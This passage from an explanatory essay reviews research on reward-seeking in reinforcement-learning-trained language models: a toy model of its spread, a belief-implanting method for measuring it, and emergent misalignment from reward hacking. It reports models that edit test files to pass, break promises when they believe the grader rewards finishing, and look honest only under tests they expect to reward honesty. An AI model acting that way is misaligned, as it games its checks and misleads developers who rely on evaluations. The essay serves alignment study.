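$$p(1-p)(s_{\text{seek}} - s_{\text{task}}) = 0.004 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-p)\,s_{\text{task}}(1-s_{\text{task}}) = 0.238$$

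The push towards better task skill is 60 times as strong as the push towards more reward-seeking. With equal learning rates, ordinary attempts reach an 80% success rate while p, the probability of reward-seeking, has barely moved from 1%. Reward-seeking, which was twice as successful at the start, then no longer has an advantage.

The result can change when the model trains on many environments. Suppose that a habit of thinking about the grader carries over completely from one environment to all the others, while task skills don't carry over at all. Each environment then strengthens the same habit slightly, but improves only its own skill. If we hold s_seek at 80%, it takes about 73 environments for reward-seeking to reach half of all attempts before the task skills catch up. If reward-seeking starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, it takes about 710.

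The essay's calculations show the same pattern. When reward-seeking starts out rarer, it needs proportionately more variety to win, so the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Simulations with differing environments, where habits carried over better between similar ones, gave a similar result.

This prediction and the CoinRun result can both be true, even though variety had the opposite effect in CoinRun, where more varied levels made the agent follow the coin. Variety removes proxies that fail in some environments, such as "go right", but it can't remove "do what the grader rewards" in this way, because that rule earns full reward in every training environment.

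The prediction holds only if reward-seeking gives better results at first, or improves faster, and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills. Skills such as arithmetic and careful reading also carry over, and if they did so fully in the model, extra environments would strengthen them as much as they strengthen reward-seeking. The equations also treat the two kinds of skill as unrelated and include no penalty for the extra reasoning. The essay proposes testing the equations on small language models whose starting habits and skills researchers can set.

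### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An agent that aims at reward should behave differently when its beliefs about reward change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) uses this idea to measure reward-seeking directly. It defines reward-seeking as how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a test's scoring program or a monitor during use.

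Reading the model's reasoning is less reliable, since a model can act on such beliefs without writing them down, and what it writes often doesn't match what it does. Putting the grader's preferences in the prompt can also mislead, because some models recognised setups of this kind as tests and chose the user's preference because they thought that would score better. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives an example in which the prompt method worked. A user asked a model for a random odd number, a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

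The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and internal memos, that treated an invented fact as true. They then trained the model under study to predict this text, as in ordinary pretraining. The documents described what graders or people preferred but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

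A single belief isn't enough. If a model learns that the grader rewards one style of programming and then adopts it, the model may be pleasing the grader, or it may have concluded that users like that style too. So the researchers trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers style f and another party prefers the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, the two preferences are swapped. The measure is

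$$\text{gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers it} - \text{rate of } f \text{ when the other party prefers it}$$

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks around text in a program. The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. The experiment used about 4,600 documents for each party's preference.

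To check the method, the researchers trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly identified the favoured party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still favoured the grader slightly on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader.

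They then studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the three other parties grew in the grader's favour from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to every authority. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

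The researchers also tested a choice with higher stakes than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but its task then turned out to require that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
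|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before this belief training, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as in the 87% condition. The new beliefs therefore made a usually dishonest model keep its word when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, rather than making an honest model dishonest. The model would look trustworthy in a test that it expected to reward honesty, which could easily mislead its developers. The gap was also small early in training and large late in training in a second scenario, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report to regulators.

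A further comparison used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with rewards for passing tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On one style choice in short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for another open model, Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the gpt-oss model had apparently learned something broader than that one way of cheating. Redwood's researchers had independently judged that it became reward-seeking more readily than Kimi did.

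Højmark and colleagues report related evidence from Anthropic's models. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of the attempts it sampled from reinforcement learning, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This suggests that the representation influences what the model does, though a model can be aware of a grader without aiming to please it.

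### What the measurement can and can't settle

The o3 result comes from one training run of one model, and the checkpoints lacked the safety training that a released model receives. It doesn't show how often the released o3 would have broken a promise. Most of the tasks were short. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't check, and future models could notice the implanted beliefs and hide their real preferences. When the method finds no gap, the model may not be a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs. Comparisons between checkpoints are more reliable than the size of any single gap, because every checkpoint was trained on the same documents.

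The measure also doesn't distinguish *terminal* reward-seeking, where the model values the grader's approval for its own sake, from *instrumental* reward-seeking, where it seeks approval for another aim, such as avoiding retraining. Both kinds of model would side with the grader as long as grading mattered to them. In the table of motives for the coding agent, these are the agent that wants reward and the agent that wants power later.

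The result contradicts the broad reading of Turner's argument, which holds that reward shapes a policy without making it pursue what is rewarded. The late checkpoint's behaviour depended strongly on its beliefs about the grader, and this dependence grew during reinforcement learning. Turner's concession about pretrained models explains how that could happen. The o3 model had learned about graders before the run began, so training could strengthen its existing thoughts about them.

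The experiment didn't refute his narrower claim, because it didn't test it. In the broken-promise scenario, finishing the task earned the reward, so the model never had to choose between getting the reward and finishing the task. It also didn't try to change the reward signal. A test of the claim would have to offer that choice and give the model access to the process that calculates its reward.

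*Physics of RL* would lead us to expect the rise during training if reward-seeking helped in many environments. But Højmark and colleagues did not vary the number of environments, so a longer run or growing ability could also explain the trend. Training copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with the same total number of updates, would be a much better test.

### When learned hacking spreads

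A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may also misbehave outside programming. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents, then used reinforcement learning in some of the programming environments that the company uses for its real products. The models that learned to hack the rewards also misbehaved in settings unrelated to the programming tasks. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Jan Betley and colleagues had earlier produced it by training models to imitate insecure code. Some of those models then produced malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans.

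One explanation is based on how networks generalise. The model represents its developers as wanting a working program, but it is rewarded for something else. An update that strengthens "edit the test file" may also strengthen a more general pattern, such as "ignore what the developers want when doing so is advantageous". Both patterns fit the rewarded response equally well, but only the general one affects behaviour outside programming.

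If this is right, the instructions in the training prompt should matter, because they determine whether a rewarded hack is disobedient. If the prompt says "solve the problem properly" and the model edits the tests, the reward reinforces disobedience. Rewarding the same edit no longer does so if the prompt says that any way of passing the tests is acceptable. Permitting the hack in this way is known as *inoculation prompting*, and MacDiarmid and colleagues were among those who tested it. According to Højmark and colleagues, it only partly reduces the spread of misbehaviour. Jan Dubiński and colleagues found in 2026 that common remedies can hide the misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

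Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt but not the reward function or the rewarded action. Since this changes how the learned behaviour generalises, the reward alone can't determine what a model learns to aim at. A drawback is that the model still learns to hack, and developers have to rely on it to stop when the prompt no longer permits hacking.

Other researchers have found less spread from reward hacking to broader misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute found some of the same effect outside a company's production systems. They published code and model checkpoints so that others could study it. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) describes a model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. The model learned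 hacks suited to particular contexts and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become more broadly misaligned. Outside those contexts, it did little more than pursue success or reward where this was fairly easy.

The synthetic documents may account for part of the difference. A model already trained on documents about reward hacking might be more likely to connect its own hacks with other bad behaviour, though the studies also differed in their models and environments. Anthropic's researchers have also produced a model that hacked in programming tasks but behaved well in ordinary conversation, which Mallen and Shlegeris cite as an example of a motive that depends on context. Testing such a model only in conversation would not reveal the hacking.
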